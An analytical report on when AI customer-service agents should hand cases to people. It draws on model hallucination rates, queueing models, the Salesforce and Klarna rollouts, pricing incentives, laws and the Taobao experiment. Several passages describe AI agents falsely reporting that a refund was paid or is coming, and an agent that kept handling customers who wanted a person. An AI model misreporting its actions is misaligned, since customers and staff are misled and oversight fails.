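The firm's *hallucination rate* is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not get fully right. It measures how often a model guesses wrongly when it could have declined or given a partial answer, not the share of all answers that are wrong.

| Model | Developer | Hallucination rate | Published (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 59% | November |
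| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 55% | November |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 50% | October |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Google | 11% | October |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 4% | October |

The November figures are from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026), and the October figures are from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The rate can change quickly from one model to the next. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a fall from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. The rate then rose to 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, while its score on the firm's overall index improved.

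The test also produces a score, which adds one point for each correct answer, subtracts one for each wrong answer and gives zero for declining to answer. Answering therefore raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right is above 50%, which makes 50% the threshold for answering. Many companies would want a higher threshold.

A stricter threshold changes which model looks best. Carbon answered 58% of the questions correctly, and its hallucination rate implies about 5 wrong answers per 100 questions. Claude's score of 48 and hallucination rate of 50% imply about 65 right and 17 wrong, which is more than three times as many errors as Carbon made. If every question a model didn't answer went to a person for $8, every wrong answer cost $80, and partial answers counted as unanswered, 100 questions would cost about $1,500 with Claude and $670 with Carbon. Claude would be cheaper only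 if a wrong answer cost less than about $13.

These dollar figures are a poor guide to costs at a refund desk, where the agent can look up the order and read the policy, and the questions are much easier. But they do show that when a company needs a model to decide which cases go to a person, picking the one with the most correct answers can be expensive.

### What a queue changes

The formula treats a person's time as a fixed $8. In a busy call centre the real cost is higher, because each case passed to an expert keeps another customer waiting. The gatekeeper model by Dada and colleagues accounts for this. They developed it after interviewing BlackBeltHelp, a company that runs help desks for universities.

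The gatekeeper in the main version is a human employee with an ordered list of solutions to try, each with a known duration and chance of working. After a failed attempt, the employee can continue to the next solution, or make a warm or cold transfer to an expert. In a warm transfer, the employee waits until an expert is free and then briefs them, which saves some of the expert's time. A cold transfer frees the employee at once, but the expert starts from nothing, takes longer and costs the firm more.

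The best choice depends on whether another customer has just arrived and whether an expert is free. Under some combinations of costs, the best rule looks like this:

| | No expert free | Expert free |
|---|---|---|
| No new customer | Continue | Warm transfer |
| New customer | Cold transfer | Warm transfer |

If no new customer is waiting and no expert is free, the employee may as well try something else. If a new customer arrives while all the experts are busy, the employee makes a cold transfer, because waiting to brief an expert would mean turning the new customer away.

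There are 81 ways to fill in such a table, but Dada and colleagues prove that only 11 can be best, and that any particular firm has to consider just three or four. A new arrival makes cold transfers more attractive without changing the value of the other two choices, and a free expert makes warm transfers more attractive in the same way. So if continuing is right when someone new has arrived, it must also be right when nobody has.

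The choice between warm and cold transfers depends on the value of the employee's time. If a warm transfer saves $6 of the expert's time and takes the employee four minutes, each of which would otherwise earn the firm $1, it costs $4 and is worth doing. If the employee first has to wait five minutes for an expert, the cost rises to $9 and a cold transfer is better. In the model, the more profitable the line, the more often the firm should use cold transfers, even though customers dislike them.

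Simple rules do almost as well as optimal ones. The researchers generated 1.2 million random problems for each of several list lengths and tried rules of the form "make this many attempts, then transfer", where the number could depend on how busy things were. Such a rule was optimal in more than 95% of the problems. In another version, with room for six waiting customers and only cold transfers, the firm did nearly as well as possible by transferring after a failed attempt whenever at least three customers were waiting. This gives some support to the crude counters companies already use, such as offering a transfer after three failed turns, though a counter that ignores the queue loses part of the benefit.

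The threshold formula can also account for the queue if c_l includes the delay that an escalation causes for everyone else. This is again an extension, and the numbers are invented. At noon, when every expert is busy, an escalation might cost $20, which lowers the threshold from 90% to 75%. At three in the morning, when staff are idle, it might cost $2, which raises the threshold to 97.5%. The system would then keep a refund decision with 85% confidence at noon but escalate the same decision at night. Some managers will find that unfair to the customer who writes at noon. Lowering the threshold is also risky if the queue is long because something new has gone wrong, since the system would then handle more cases itself when its estimates are least reliable.

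Automation can also change what the human gatekeepers should do. In one numerical example by Dada and colleagues, a firm without a chatbot earns the most with three employees who transfer every customer after one failed attempt, for a profit of 1.70 per period. Adding a chatbot that solves about 30% of requests raises the profit to 2.40. If the employees then stop transferring customers and see each request through, the profit rises to 2.70, because better service attracts more customers. Cutting the staff to two raises it to 2.82. These two staffing changes account for more than a third of the total gain.

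The gatekeeper model leaves out the danger of wrong actions, which the threshold formula is about. It assumes that a failed attempt only takes time, that everyone can see it failed, and that the expert always solves the problem in the end. It therefore can't represent an AI agent that pays the wrong refund and reports success. The threshold formula leaves out the queue, so a company that takes its rule from either one alone ignores either the harm from wrong actions or the delay from queueing.

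### Costs that companies can rarely measure

The person's time is the easiest of these quantities to price, since payroll records and handling times give most of its cost. The cost of a wrong action is much harder to estimate, and DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju list their assumption that costs are known and fixed among the limits of their work.

An audit of payments can find a refund that a shop paid by mistake, but not one it wrongly refused. After a wrong refusal, the shop keeps the money and loses only if the customer complains, disputes the card charge or shops elsewhere, and few customers who leave explain why. The formula's result depends on whose losses are counted, which the formula itself can't determine. If only the shop's losses count, a wrong refusal may look like a gain, and the formula would then never send a refusal to a person. If the $300 that the customer lost also counts, the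 threshold is about 97%.

The person's error rate is also mostly unknown, because measuring it requires a second person to redo the work, and companies seldom pay for that on ordinary cases.

A wrong estimate of these costs can greatly change how many cases go to a person. If a manager knows only that a mistake costs between $40 and $400, the threshold could be anywhere from 80% to 98%. In the evenly spread caseload above, an 80% threshold would escalate 60% of cases, while a 98% threshold would escalate 96%.

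A company that already has a threshold can use the formula in reverse, dividing the cost of a person's time by one minus the threshold to find the cost it implicitly assigns to a mistake. If a person's time costs $8 and the system acts whenever it is at least 70% sure, the implied cost of a wrong action is about $27. A manager who doesn't know the true cost of wrongly refusing a refund may still be able to say whether $27 is too low.

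## How companies arrived at their escalation rates

Companies rarely say how they chose an escalation rate, and those that do seldom describe a calculation. The best-documented cases are Salesforce and Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay later. Both automated quickly, then made it easier for customers to reach a person after seeing that some were frustrated. Neither company's public account includes an estimate of what a wrong answer costs, which the threshold formula requires.

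### Salesforce's move from 1% to 5%

Salesforce planned a four-week rollout, starting with a small release in which the team read every conversation. In an interview nine months later with VentureBeat, a technology news site, Bernard Slowey, the executive who led the launch, recalled 126 conversations in the first week. According to Salesforce, its chief executive, Marc Benioff, checked on the rollout after a few weeks and told the team it was being too conservative, so the team sped up. By summer 2025 the agent was handling about 45,000 conversations a week, far more than a small team can read.

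Early on, Salesforce's agent passed only 1% of conversations to a person. "We were literally high fiving each other," Slowey told VentureBeat. Then the team read the conversations and found them "terrible". Customers wanted a person, but the agent kept trying to help them itself. Salesforce made it easier to reach one, and the rate rose to about 5%.

A company could have a 1% escalation rate because few customers need a person or because few can reach one. The team found out which was true only by reading the transcripts. At 45,000 conversations a week, 450 people would reach staff at a 1% rate and 2,250 at 5%, so the earlier setup would have kept about 1,800 more people a week from reaching staff. Some of them would have managed without help, but Salesforce has not said how many.

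Slowey said he felt good about a 5% escalation rate, but he did not explain why it was better than 3% or 10%. Joe Inzerillo, Salesforce's chief digital officer, said satisfaction improved once customers who needed a person reached one faster, though he gave no scores. Salesforce says it no longer regards an escalation as a failure, which is sensible but doesn't help managers decide when to stop loosening the escalation rules.

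### A second account of the same rate

In another interview that summer, about the same milestone of one million conversations, Slowey said the company had cut the handoff rate from 26% at launch to 5%. The two accounts differ on whether the rate rose or fell as the service improved.

The two accounts are not obviously consistent. The rate may have started at 26%, dropped to 1% and then risen to 5%. The agent at first mistook "live chat" for a request for a person, which would have raised the first figure, and the team may have overcorrected. The 1% is also unlikely to have come from the first week, because the first release was so small. One percent of its 126 conversations is about one customer, while 26% is about 33.

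But Slowey did not describe that sequence in either interview. He may also have used two definitions, such as transfers to a live chat and newly opened support cases. Dated counts would settle the matter, but without them, the two accounts agree only on the endpoint of about 5%.

### The tenth that neither figure covers

VentureBeat reports that the agent resolved 84% of queries, and Salesforce puts the figure at around 85%. If the resolution rate and the 5% that went to a person refer to the same set of conversations, which Salesforce does not confirm, then 10–11% of conversations, or between 4,500 and 5,000 a week, were neither resolved by the agent nor passed to a person. That is about twice as many as reached a person.

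Some of those customers may have found what they needed and left without saying so, while others may have given up or left with a wrong answer. Inzerillo told VentureBeat that at a 5% handoff rate, the "vast, vast, vast majority" of the other 95% of cases were solved. Based on the 84% figure in the same article, more than one in ten of those cases would be unsolved.

Many of the conversations the agent resolved probably saved no staff time. Salesforce said in the same article that the agent had reduced the volume of support cases by 5%. At 45,000 conversations a week and 84% resolved, the agent was settling about 38,000 problems a week. If each would otherwise have become a case for staff, a 5% reduction would mean that staff had been receiving about 750,000 cases a week, which is close to the total number of visits to the help site (3 to 4 million a month). At the average volume since launch,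 about 26,000 conversations a week, staff would still have been receiving around 430,000 cases a week. Without the agent, most of the people it helped would probably have read a help article instead of contacting staff.

### Klarna's two-thirds

Klarna launched an assistant built on OpenAI's models in early 2024. According to OpenAI, the assistant had 2.3 million conversations in its first month, two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats. Klarna said the assistant did as much work as 700 full-time agents and estimated it would add $40 million to its 2024 profit.

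That estimate is the closest either company has come to publishing a cost calculation. If the first month's volume had continued all year, the estimate would work out to about $1.45 per conversation, which gives a rough idea of what Klarna saved when the assistant kept a case. The figure can't be used to set a threshold for escalation because it doesn't include what Klarna lost when the assistant got a case wrong.

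Klarna's savings were also measured against a low baseline. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, admitted that the company had not been especially good at phone menus and help pages, as March (2025) reported in *Klarna Isn’t Backing Down from AI in Customer Service*. The two-thirds presumably included some questions that another company's website would already have answered.

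Gergely Orosz, a technology writer, tested Klarna's assistant in 2024 and found that it recited the company's documentation accurately, then quickly passed him to a person. "It acts basically as a filter to get to customer support," he wrote in a post quoted in *As Klarna flips from AI-first to hiring people again* (Ivanova, 2025). This is one tester's experience, but it suggests that at least some customers could reach staff easily from the start.

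In May 2025 Siemiatkowski told Bloomberg that cost had been "a too predominant evaluation factor" and that the result was "lower quality". He promised that customers would always be able to reach a person. News outlets reported that Klarna was abandoning its AI strategy. About a week later he denied this to Kantrowitz (2025, *Klarna CEO*) and said the assistant was taking on more work, including explaining to customers why Klarna had turned them down for a service.

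| Date | Share of chats automated | Equivalent full-time staff, according to Klarna | What Klarna said about people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2024 | two-thirds | 700 | The assistant matches staff on customer satisfaction |
| May 2025 | two-thirds | 800 | Customers can always reach a person |
| November 2025 | no new figure | 853 | No change announced |
| February 2026 | no new figure | no new figure | People will provide a "VIP" service |

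Klarna's staff equivalents are hard to compare. In early 2024, it equated 2.3 million conversations a month with the work of 700 people, or about 3,300 conversations each. In May 2025, it equated 1.3 million "errands" a month with the work of 800 people, or about 1,600 each. Either an errand typically takes two conversations or Klarna changed how it converts them into jobs. Klarna also gave Kantrowitz the same 25% drop in repeat inquiries and nearly the same handling times (two minutes versus 11) that it had published after the first month. It may have been repeating old measurements.

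### Was it a reversal?

Klarna had stopped recruiting, but in 2025 it did begin looking for customer service staff again. Ivanova reported that it started with two freelancers. If the 1.3 million errands were two-thirds of the total, the remaining third came to about 650,000 a month, which by Klarna's own conversion is work for roughly 400 people. Two freelancers could not have made a noticeable difference to that workload.

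Siemiatkowski's larger plan was to replace the thousands of contractors Klarna was using with skilled agents who knew its products, according to CX Dive, a trade news site. This would change who answered the remaining third of chats, but it didn't require that third to grow.

By September 2025 Klarna was also moving employees from marketing, engineering and legal work into customer service. *Klarna Redeploys Staff to Customer Service* (Fisher, 2025) relays this from a Business Insider report based on accounts from three employees. The number of people moved isn't publicly known. The transfers suggest that Klarna was short of support staff, although they also gave work to people whose previous roles it no longer considered a priority.

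Klarna's spending on support rose in total but fell per user. CX Dive (2025) reported in November that the assistant had saved $60 million, while customer service and operations had cost $50 million in the third quarter, up from $42 million a year earlier. Kate Leggett, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, told the site that Klarna had "overpivoted to cost containment" and wondered whether its stock market listing that September had influenced how it presented the savings. But Klarna's active users had grown by 32% over the same year, so the cost per user fell from about 49 cents to 44. Klarna's *Second Quarter 2025 Results* (2025) reports costs of $48 million, up from $47 million a year earlier, which is a larger drop per user, from about 55 cents to 43. Many of the new users came from Stocard, an app that Klarna had absorbed, and they may contact support less often.

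Klarna's reversal was therefore more in its hiring and public message than in its automation. The assistant handled two-thirds of chats both before and after the admission. That share could have stayed the same even if Klarna made it easier to reach a person, because the assistant may also have learned to handle harder questions.

On a podcast in early 2026, Siemiatkowski again said that Klarna had focused too much on cost, according to *Klarna Recruits Its Own Customers as Service Reps* (Mitchell, 2026). He said AI would provide basic service and people would provide a "VIP" service, open to everyone who wanted a human connection. He also expected Klarna's total workforce to shrink from more than 3,000 to below 2,000 by 2030. The article also reports that Klarna was hiring enthusiastic customers to answer questions part-time. Klarna last gave any of these outlets a figure for its automated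 share in May 2025, so their reports do not show whether the share had changed by late 2026.

Klarna seems to have found its problem much as Salesforce did, by paying attention to customers. Klarna said in its second-quarter release that senior managers listen to recordings of customers every week. Leggett said customers had complained that answers were generic and that the assistant couldn't handle complicated questions. Klarna maintained that satisfaction had not dropped after the launch. Both may be right, because complicated questions were far fewer than the millions of simple payment questions, so bad experiences with them would barely lower average satisfaction.

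### How prices and targets push rates down

Salesforce's team celebrated a 1% escalation rate even though Salesforce both sold and used the software. When the seller and user are separate companies, their contract can make a low rate even more attractive.

Many vendors charge for each resolved conversation, so they earn nothing from one that ends with a transfer to a person. Intercom, for example, introduced its agent Fin in 2023 at 99 cents per resolution. The business buying the software pays about a dollar when the software handles a case and several dollars in wages when an employee does, so both companies have a financial reason to avoid transfers.

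In the invented shop from earlier, 30 of 100 conversations went to a person. Suppose the vendor charges $1 for every conversation that ends without a transfer, and a person's time costs $8 per case. The shop then hides the button for reaching a person, and 10 of those 30 customers give up.

| | Button visible | Button hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Paid to the vendor | $70 | $80 |
| Paid for staff time | $240 | $160 |
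| Shop's total cost | $310 | $240 |
| Escalation rate | 30% | 20% |
| Customers who actually got help from the software | 45 | 45 |

The shop saves $70 and the vendor earns $10 more, while ten more customers go without help. If the vendor could charge only for the 45 problems it actually solved, its bill would be $45 either way and it would gain nothing from hiding the button. The shop would still save $80 in wages. A stricter definition of "resolved" would remove the vendor's incentive to hide the button, but the shop would still have one, at least until losing customers reduced its sales.

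Charging per resolution has the advantage of rewarding the vendor for improving the software. Salesforce originally charged $2 per conversation for its agent, whatever the outcome. A vendor paid that way loses nothing when it transfers a customer, but earns nothing extra for solving the problem. A contract could combine the two by paying for a resolution only if the customer doesn't come back about the same problem, on any channel, within, say, two weeks.

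Targets inside a company can have the same effect as prices. A manager whose bonus depends on containment can improve the figure by fixing the software or, more quickly, by making transfers harder. Penalties for transfers can also reduce them too much, as in the experiments by Hathaway and colleagues. Mitchell sees a similar problem across the industry, where teams treat containment and deflection as the strategy when they should only be measures of it. It is harder to say how much prices and targets lower real escalation rates, because the evidence is mostly reasoning, laboratory results and cases like Salesforce's. A good test would compare similar businesses that use the same software under different contracts.

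### What customers want

Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March 2026. Of these, 87% considered it essential for companies that use generative AI in customer service to offer a way to reach a person. Half said their interactions were easier when companies used generative AI. A customer can like a fast automated reply and still want to reach a person when it fails. Respondents who were unwilling to use AI for support most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds.

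A company can't use the survey to work out what its escalation rate should be, because people who want the option of reaching a person may not use it. Salesforce says its customers can always ask for a person, and only about 5% of conversations end up with one. A company selling complicated insurance might offer the same option and find that 40% do.

Eric Keller, the Gartner analyst who presented the results, advised companies not to make AI a compulsory first step for every issue. He said the software should attempt a resolution only when its confidence is high, which is the threshold rule. He also said that customers who go through several failed attempts before reaching a person are less likely to use the tool again. If so, a customer may go straight to staff next time with a question the software could have answered, a harm that the formula in the previous section leaves out.

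Escalation rates may also change for reasons outside a company's control. In their most recent service interaction, Gartner's respondents were about three times as likely to have used an outside tool such as ChatGPT or Gemini as the company's own chatbot. If those tools answer the easy questions first, the company's system will receive harder questions on average and escalate a larger share of them, even with unchanged settings. A rate that was reasonable in 2024 could then be too low in 2026.

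### Laws that guarantee a route to a person

Some governments no longer leave this choice entirely to companies. Their rules generally give customers the right to a person on request, regardless of the software's confidence or the cost of staff time, but don't set an escalation rate.

Spain has one of the most specific laws, Law 10/2025 on customer services. It took effect on 28 December 2025 and gives companies until 28 December 2026 to adapt. It covers providers of basic services such as energy, water and telecoms, whatever their size, and large companies in other sectors. These companies may not offer only automated help, and customers can ask for a person. For phone calls, the law sets a target of answering 95% of requests for a person within three minutes on average.

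The time limit matters because a right to reach a person helps little if the wait is an hour. It also limits the queue-based approach from the previous section, in which a system keeps more cases when staff are busy. A Spanish energy company could still do that with customers who haven't asked for a person, but it must quickly connect those who have, so it needs enough staff for its busy hours. The law does much less for customers who don't know anything is wrong, for example because an AI agent has falsely told them that a refund is coming.

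The EU's rule is narrower. Directive 2023/2673 covers financial services that consumers buy at a distance, for example online or by phone, and member states had to apply it from 19 June 2026. If the seller uses online tools such as chatbots, the consumer has the right to request and obtain human intervention before signing the contract. After signing, the right applies only "in justified cases". The directive sets no maximum wait, and where another EU law has its own rules on explaining a particular product, those rules apply instead. Most of the cases discussed so far, such as a missing refund or a frozen withdrawal, come up after the sale, so how much the directive helps those customers depends on what national regulators and courts accept as justified.

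The United States has proposals but no general federal right to reach a person. In August 2024 the CFPB said it planned a rule that would let customers of financial companies reach a person by pressing one button, but it did not publish a draft before the change of administration in January 2025. In July 2025 Senators Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, and Jim Justice, a Republican, introduced the Keep Call Centers in America Act. The bill would require companies to tell customers when they are dealing with AI and to transfer them on request to a person in the United States. It is partly a jobs measure, since it would also penalise companies that move call centres abroad. The bill will expire when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

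## What happens after a person takes over

A customer who reaches a person may already have explained the problem twice and lost patience, and the employee may not know what the software has tried. The best evidence on how such cases end comes from a randomised experiment that Taobao, a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba, ran in August 2024. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* reports the results.

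### The Taobao experiment

Taobao's support service relied on about 38,000 remote gig workers, who typically handled three chats at once. In May 2024 Alibaba developed an AI agent that could handle some of these chats. It identified the issue from order data and earlier chats, asked follow-up questions, and applied the same written procedures as the workers. Alibaba gave it only standardised issues, which the researchers call "AI-eligible". These made up 5.8% of the chats in the study.

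The study covered 647 workers and 680,676 chats. For the first two weeks of August, all of the workers handled chats without the agent. From 15 to 31 August, 302 of them, chosen at random, supervised the agent on eligible chats and handled all other chats themselves, while the other 345 continued to work without it. The two groups had performed similarly beforehand.

Each eligible chat had a supervisor, who could watch it on a screen and step in at any time. Because supervisors couldn't watch everything, Alibaba added two monitoring algorithms. One looked for wording that suggested frustration or other negative emotions. The other checked whether the customer had moved on to something outside the agent's scope. When either found a high risk of failure, the system passed the chat to the supervisor, who had to finish it.

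In one example from the paper, a customer had paid 653 for a product but was refunded only 598. The agent first guessed that the question was about a closed transaction, then sent a standard reply saying the refund had gone through without problems. After three rounds of messages, a worker took over, asked for the order number, and found a service fee that the customer had left out of the refund request. The worker refunded the difference, and the customer thanked them.

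### Four kinds of chat

The researchers sorted 11,069 supervised chats by whether a person took over and why. They compared each chat with a similar one that a worker without the agent had handled from start to finish.

| What happened | Share of chats | Duration | Repeat contacts within 7 days | Rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical escalation: the algorithm found a request beyond the agent's abilities | 44.1% | +21% | no clear change | no clear change |
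| Emotional escalation: the algorithm found frustration or doubt | 8.6% | +50% | +6.0 points | −0.93 |
| The supervisor stepped in first | 12.3% | +10% | −3.2 points (weak evidence) | −0.52 |
| No escalation | 35.0% | −48% | no clear change | −0.86 |

The duration figures differ from those in the paper's text, which reports coefficients on a logarithmic scale as if they were percentages, giving, for example, 40.8% instead of 50% for emotional escalations. Across the study, the average chat lasted just under eight minutes and the average rating was 3.57. After 43% of chats, the customer got in touch again about the same issue within a week.

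The escalation rate was 65%, which is very high for issues that Alibaba had selected as standardised. Few chats were eligible, so the agent finished only about 2% of all chats alone.

Staff repaired the technical failures well. Those chats took 21% longer, which would add about a minute and a half to an average chat, and customers rated the service as highly as if a person had handled it throughout. Emotional escalations took 50% longer than comparable chats, and customers still came back more often and gave much lower ratings.

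But most of the drop in ratings came from chats that nobody took over. Weighting each rating change by its share of chats gives an overall drop of about 0.45 points. Chats that the agent finished alone account for two-thirds of that drop, and emotional escalations for less than a fifth. The researchers attribute the low ratings for unescalated chats to the agent's style of communication, because these customers came back no more often than customers served by people.

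The evidence that the agent solved problems as reliably as people did is weaker than the paper's summary implies. When the researchers compared the randomised groups of workers day by day, the rate of repeat contacts on eligible chats was 2.3 percentage points higher with the agent, a difference that could have been due to chance. In an hour-by-hour comparison, the difference was 2.5 points and statistically significant.

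### Why the emotional escalations went worst

Emotional escalations tended to come late in a chat. The paper's averages suggest that these customers had exchanged about seven rounds of messages with the agent before a person took over, compared with about three in technical escalations. Their negative feelings had been building up during those rounds. Supervisors who stepped in on their own initiative did so earlier, after roughly four rounds.

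The researchers think the workers also tried less hard. They measured what workers did after taking over and used a language model to score the content of the workers' messages. Human raters agreed with the model's scores more than 90% of the time.

| After the takeover | Technical | Emotional | Supervisor stepped in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages from the worker | 10.0 | 8.9 | 9.9 |
| Rounds of messages with the worker | 5.5 | 5.1 | 5.4 |
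| Worker's share of all rounds in the chat | 65% | 43% | 60% |
| Average delay before a reply | 20.0 s | 21.0 s | 18.7 s |
| Seeking information (1–3) | 1.57 | 1.47 | 1.60 |
| Offering solutions (1–3) | 1.86 | 1.71 | 1.86 |
| Chats in which the worker took the initiative | 58% | 44% | 57% |
| Empathy (1–3) | 1.73 | 1.71 | 1.69 |

In the emotional escalations, workers were about as empathetic as in other escalations but did less to solve the problem. The researchers compare this to learned helplessness, the psychological term for giving up because past effort seemed to make no difference. Lauren Xiaoyuan Lu, one of the researchers, says in Tuck School of Business' *Even With Humans in the Loop, Agentic AI Systems Struggle* that staff put in less effort because they know how hard it is to turn a bad experience around.

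Some of these measures are weaker evidence of low effort than they look. The worker's share of the rounds falls when the agent has talked for longer, however hard the worker tries. The differences in rounds and reply delay between emotional and technical escalations are small enough to be due to chance. The drop in initiative from 58% to 44% and the 11% drop in messages are stronger evidence.

Still, these averages don't adjust for differences between the cases. Payment problems made up 58% of the emotional escalations and 41% of the technical ones. An angry customer may also leave sooner, so the worker sends fewer messages. After seven rounds with the agent, there may also have been fewer questions left to ask.

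Pay could have added to the problem. Alibaba paid workers by volume for chats that were eligible for the agent, and multiplied their pay by a quality bonus only for chats that were not. A worker who thought an angry customer couldn't be satisfied therefore had little financial reason to try harder. But the same pay rule applied to technical escalations, where workers did make an effort, so pay alone can't explain the difference.

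### Was it the timing or the customer?

The researchers conclude that early intervention is essential, which may well be right, but the experiment didn't test it directly. It randomized which workers had the agent, but not which chats were escalated or when. To compare the kinds of escalation, the researchers matched chats on 12 characteristics, including the issue, the customer's history, the worker's past performance, and the sentiment and urgency of the customer's first message. They could not match on what happened later in the chat, because that depended partly on what the agent did.

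This matters because some customers get angry whoever serves them. Suppose one in ten does, and angry customers give a rating of 2 while the rest give 4. The algorithm would put the angry customers in one group, with an average rating of 2. The comparison chats, chosen because they started similarly, would include only one angry customer in ten and average 3.8. The emotional escalations would then look 1.8 points worse even if the agent had done no harm.

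The same bias makes the unescalated chats look better than they should, because the algorithm has removed the angry customers from that group. Their 0.86-point drop in ratings may understate how much customers disliked being served by the agent. The biases should largely cancel out across all four groups. The randomised comparison, which avoids this problem, found a drop of 0.41 points on eligible chats, close to the 0.45-point drop for the matched groups combined.

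The supervisors' own interventions are hard to interpret for a similar reason. The interventions may have had better results because they came early, or because supervisors chose chats they thought they could save. Alibaba's records don't show whether the problem in those chats was technical or emotional. Few customers left ratings, so the estimate for supervisors' interventions is based on 418 rated chats and the one for emotional escalations on 446, counts that include the comparison chats.

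A company could separate the effect of timing from the effect of customer type by randomising when it hands chats to a person. When the software first detected mild frustration, it would hand over half of those chats immediately and wait for stronger signs in the other half. Comparing all the chats in each half would show how much harm the delay does. It would also show how many of the early handovers were unnecessary, which matters because frustration detectors often raise false alarms.

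The agent also dates from 2024. A current model would probably understand more requests and need fewer technical escalations. Customers might not like it better, though, since the 2024 agent's ratings fell even when it seems to have solved the problem.

### Supervising the AI and serving customers

The agent had a small positive effect on chats it did not handle. Workers who supervised it received ratings 0.09 points higher on their other chats, which were also about 2% shorter. Those chats made up 94% of the total, so a small gain on them could outweigh a large loss on the eligible ones. The average rating over all chats rose by 0.055 points, though this could be due to chance.

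They attribute the gain to attention. Supervisors had as many chats open as before, but the agent was handling some of them, so they switched away from their other customers less often. On average they spent six seconds less per chat looking elsewhere, out of more than three minutes. That change is small, but it is close to the roughly eight seconds by which these chats got shorter. The quality bonus may also have encouraged workers to put any spare attention into the chats where ratings affected their pay.

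This spillover is the researchers' main argument for a mixed role, in which the same people supervise the AI and serve customers. A specialised supervisor might notice trouble sooner and step in more willingly. But specialists could lose touch with ordinary customer problems, their skills could fade, and handling one failed AI chat after another could wear them out. Lu suggests giving such workers extra training, incentives and recognition. At Taobao, the algorithm had detected frustration or doubt in only about 13% of the chats that people took over, so most of a specialist's cases would be technical, though some of the chats that supervisors took over early also involved frustrated customers.

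All the supervisors in the experiment had mixed roles, so it offers no evidence on how specialists would have done. Mixed roles may have a drawback. In *Impact of AI Adoption on the Sentiment of Customer Service Agents*, Zhang and Narayandas found that AI at a meal delivery company improved the self-reported mood of staff who worked only in chat but worsened the mood of those who also worked in other channels. The researchers suggest that AI changed what those staff compared their other work with. Their roles combined channels rather than supervision and service, so the result may not apply to Taobao. But it suggests asking staff whether they'd prefer a mixed role instead of assuming they would.

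### What a transfer should carry

In the refund example, the worker's first useful message asked the customer to confirm the order number, and the customer then repeated how much they had paid. The agent already had access to the order, and the customer had stated both amounts and sent a screenshot. A good transfer would have given the worker all of this.

In the survey by Dada and colleagues, customers preferred warm transfers and strongly disliked cold ones, though survey answers may differ from how people behave when they are actually waiting. In their numerical examples, the researchers assume that each period in service causes the customer 1 unit of discomfort before any transfer, 1.25 after a warm transfer and 2 after a cold one. They chose these values themselves.

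An AI tool that Taobao used in early 2024, before it had the agent, gives an idea of what the software could prepare. The tool only assisted workers. According to the Tuck School of Business, it read the order data and past contacts, then drafted one message describing the problem and another proposing a solution. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) studied a generative AI tool for Alibaba's service staff and found that when workers used it, customers sent more short replies of agreement, uploaded fewer pictures, and wrote shorter, simpler messages. This wasn't a transfer, but it suggests that customers have less to explain when the first message from a person already shows an understanding of the problem.

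For a transfer from an AI agent, the worker would need at least the following:

- what the customer wants, with the relevant order or account
- what the agent checked and what it found
- every refund, cancellation or other change it made
- anything it promised the customer
- why the case was escalated

The changes listed in the summary should come from the company's own records. If the software bases its summary only on the conversation, it can give the worker a false report of a refund, and the worker may then tell the customer to wait for money that isn't coming.

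Giving the person context is probably not enough by itself. Taobao's supervisors could follow a chat before taking it over, so they had much of the context a warm transfer provides, and the emotional escalations still went badly. Even when a summary saves the customer from repeating the story, it doesn't make up for seven wasted rounds of chat.

### When the person seems like another bot

A customer who has just dealt with a failed chatbot may doubt that the next reply comes from a person. Zhang and Narayandas saw this in another study, *Engaging Customers with AI in Online Chats* (2026), in which a company gave its chat staff an AI tool that suggested replies. Employees received the tool at different times between January and November 2021. The data cover 138 employees and more than 250,000 conversations, according to Harvard Business School AI Institute's *The Fast-Talking AI Chat Agent*.

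With the tool, staff replied 22% faster and their messages scored higher on empathy, information and solutions. Customers' mood also generally improved, for example when they were trying to cancel a subscription, but it barely improved for repeat complaints. These often came from recurring faults, such as delivery problems, which a better-worded message couldn't fix.

After a chatbot failed and an employee took over, customers suspected that they were still talking to a bot if the employee replied too quickly. Longer delays in these conversations improved customers' mood.

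The evidence for the finding about fast replies is weaker than the evidence for the tool's overall effect. Staff got the tool at different times, which can make the usual statistical method misleading, so the researchers repeated the main analysis with a more robust method. They still found gains in speed and mood. But the robust method needed daily averages for each employee, which combined conversations that followed a chatbot failure with all the others, so the researchers could not use it to recheck the finding about fast replies.

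The conversations also took place before ChatGPT existed, and customers may now have different ideas about how a bot writes. In any case, making people wait on purpose seems a poor remedy. At Taobao, workers replied slightly more slowly after emotional escalations than after technical ones, and the customers in the emotional escalations were still the least satisfied. Mentioning a specific detail of the problem, such as the 55 missing from the refund, would probably do more than a delay to show that someone is paying attention.

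### Customers who avoid the chatbot

Bad transfers also affect whether customers are willing to start with the software. Kagan, Dada and Hathaway (2025), in *Deploying Chatbots in Customer Service*, asked 400 people about a recent contact with customer service. More than three-quarters of those who had used a chatbot waited less than a minute, compared with a third or fewer of those who had contacted a person. But chatbots solved only 34–42% of the problems, while people solved 79–87%. The two groups may have had different kinds of problems, so the gap doesn't measure how much worse the chatbots were at the same work.

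The researchers then tested how people weigh a quick start against the risk of a transfer. In the first experiment, 597 participants chose repeatedly between waiting in line for a person who was certain to solve the problem and starting at once with a chatbot that might fail. If the chatbot failed, they would have to join a line and go through a second stage with a person. Participants sat through three of their choices in real time, so they had a reason to choose carefully.

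Suppose a chatbot serves customers immediately and takes 20 seconds, while a person takes 40 seconds, including a 20-second wait. If the chatbot succeeds half the time, starting with it also takes 40 seconds on average, because half the customers then need another 40 seconds to get help from a person. If it succeeds 75% of the time, the average falls to 30 seconds, and anyone who only wants to save time should choose it.

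Many participants didn't. The researchers traced this to three causes by changing one feature at a time:

- **Transfers.** In one version, nothing was uncertain and nothing mentioned a chatbot. The second channel simply always had two stages. Participants who cared only about time would have picked it in 5.5 of every 11 choices, but they picked it about 4.4 times.
- **Uncertainty.** When the second stage became a matter of chance, with the same average time, participants chose that channel even less often.
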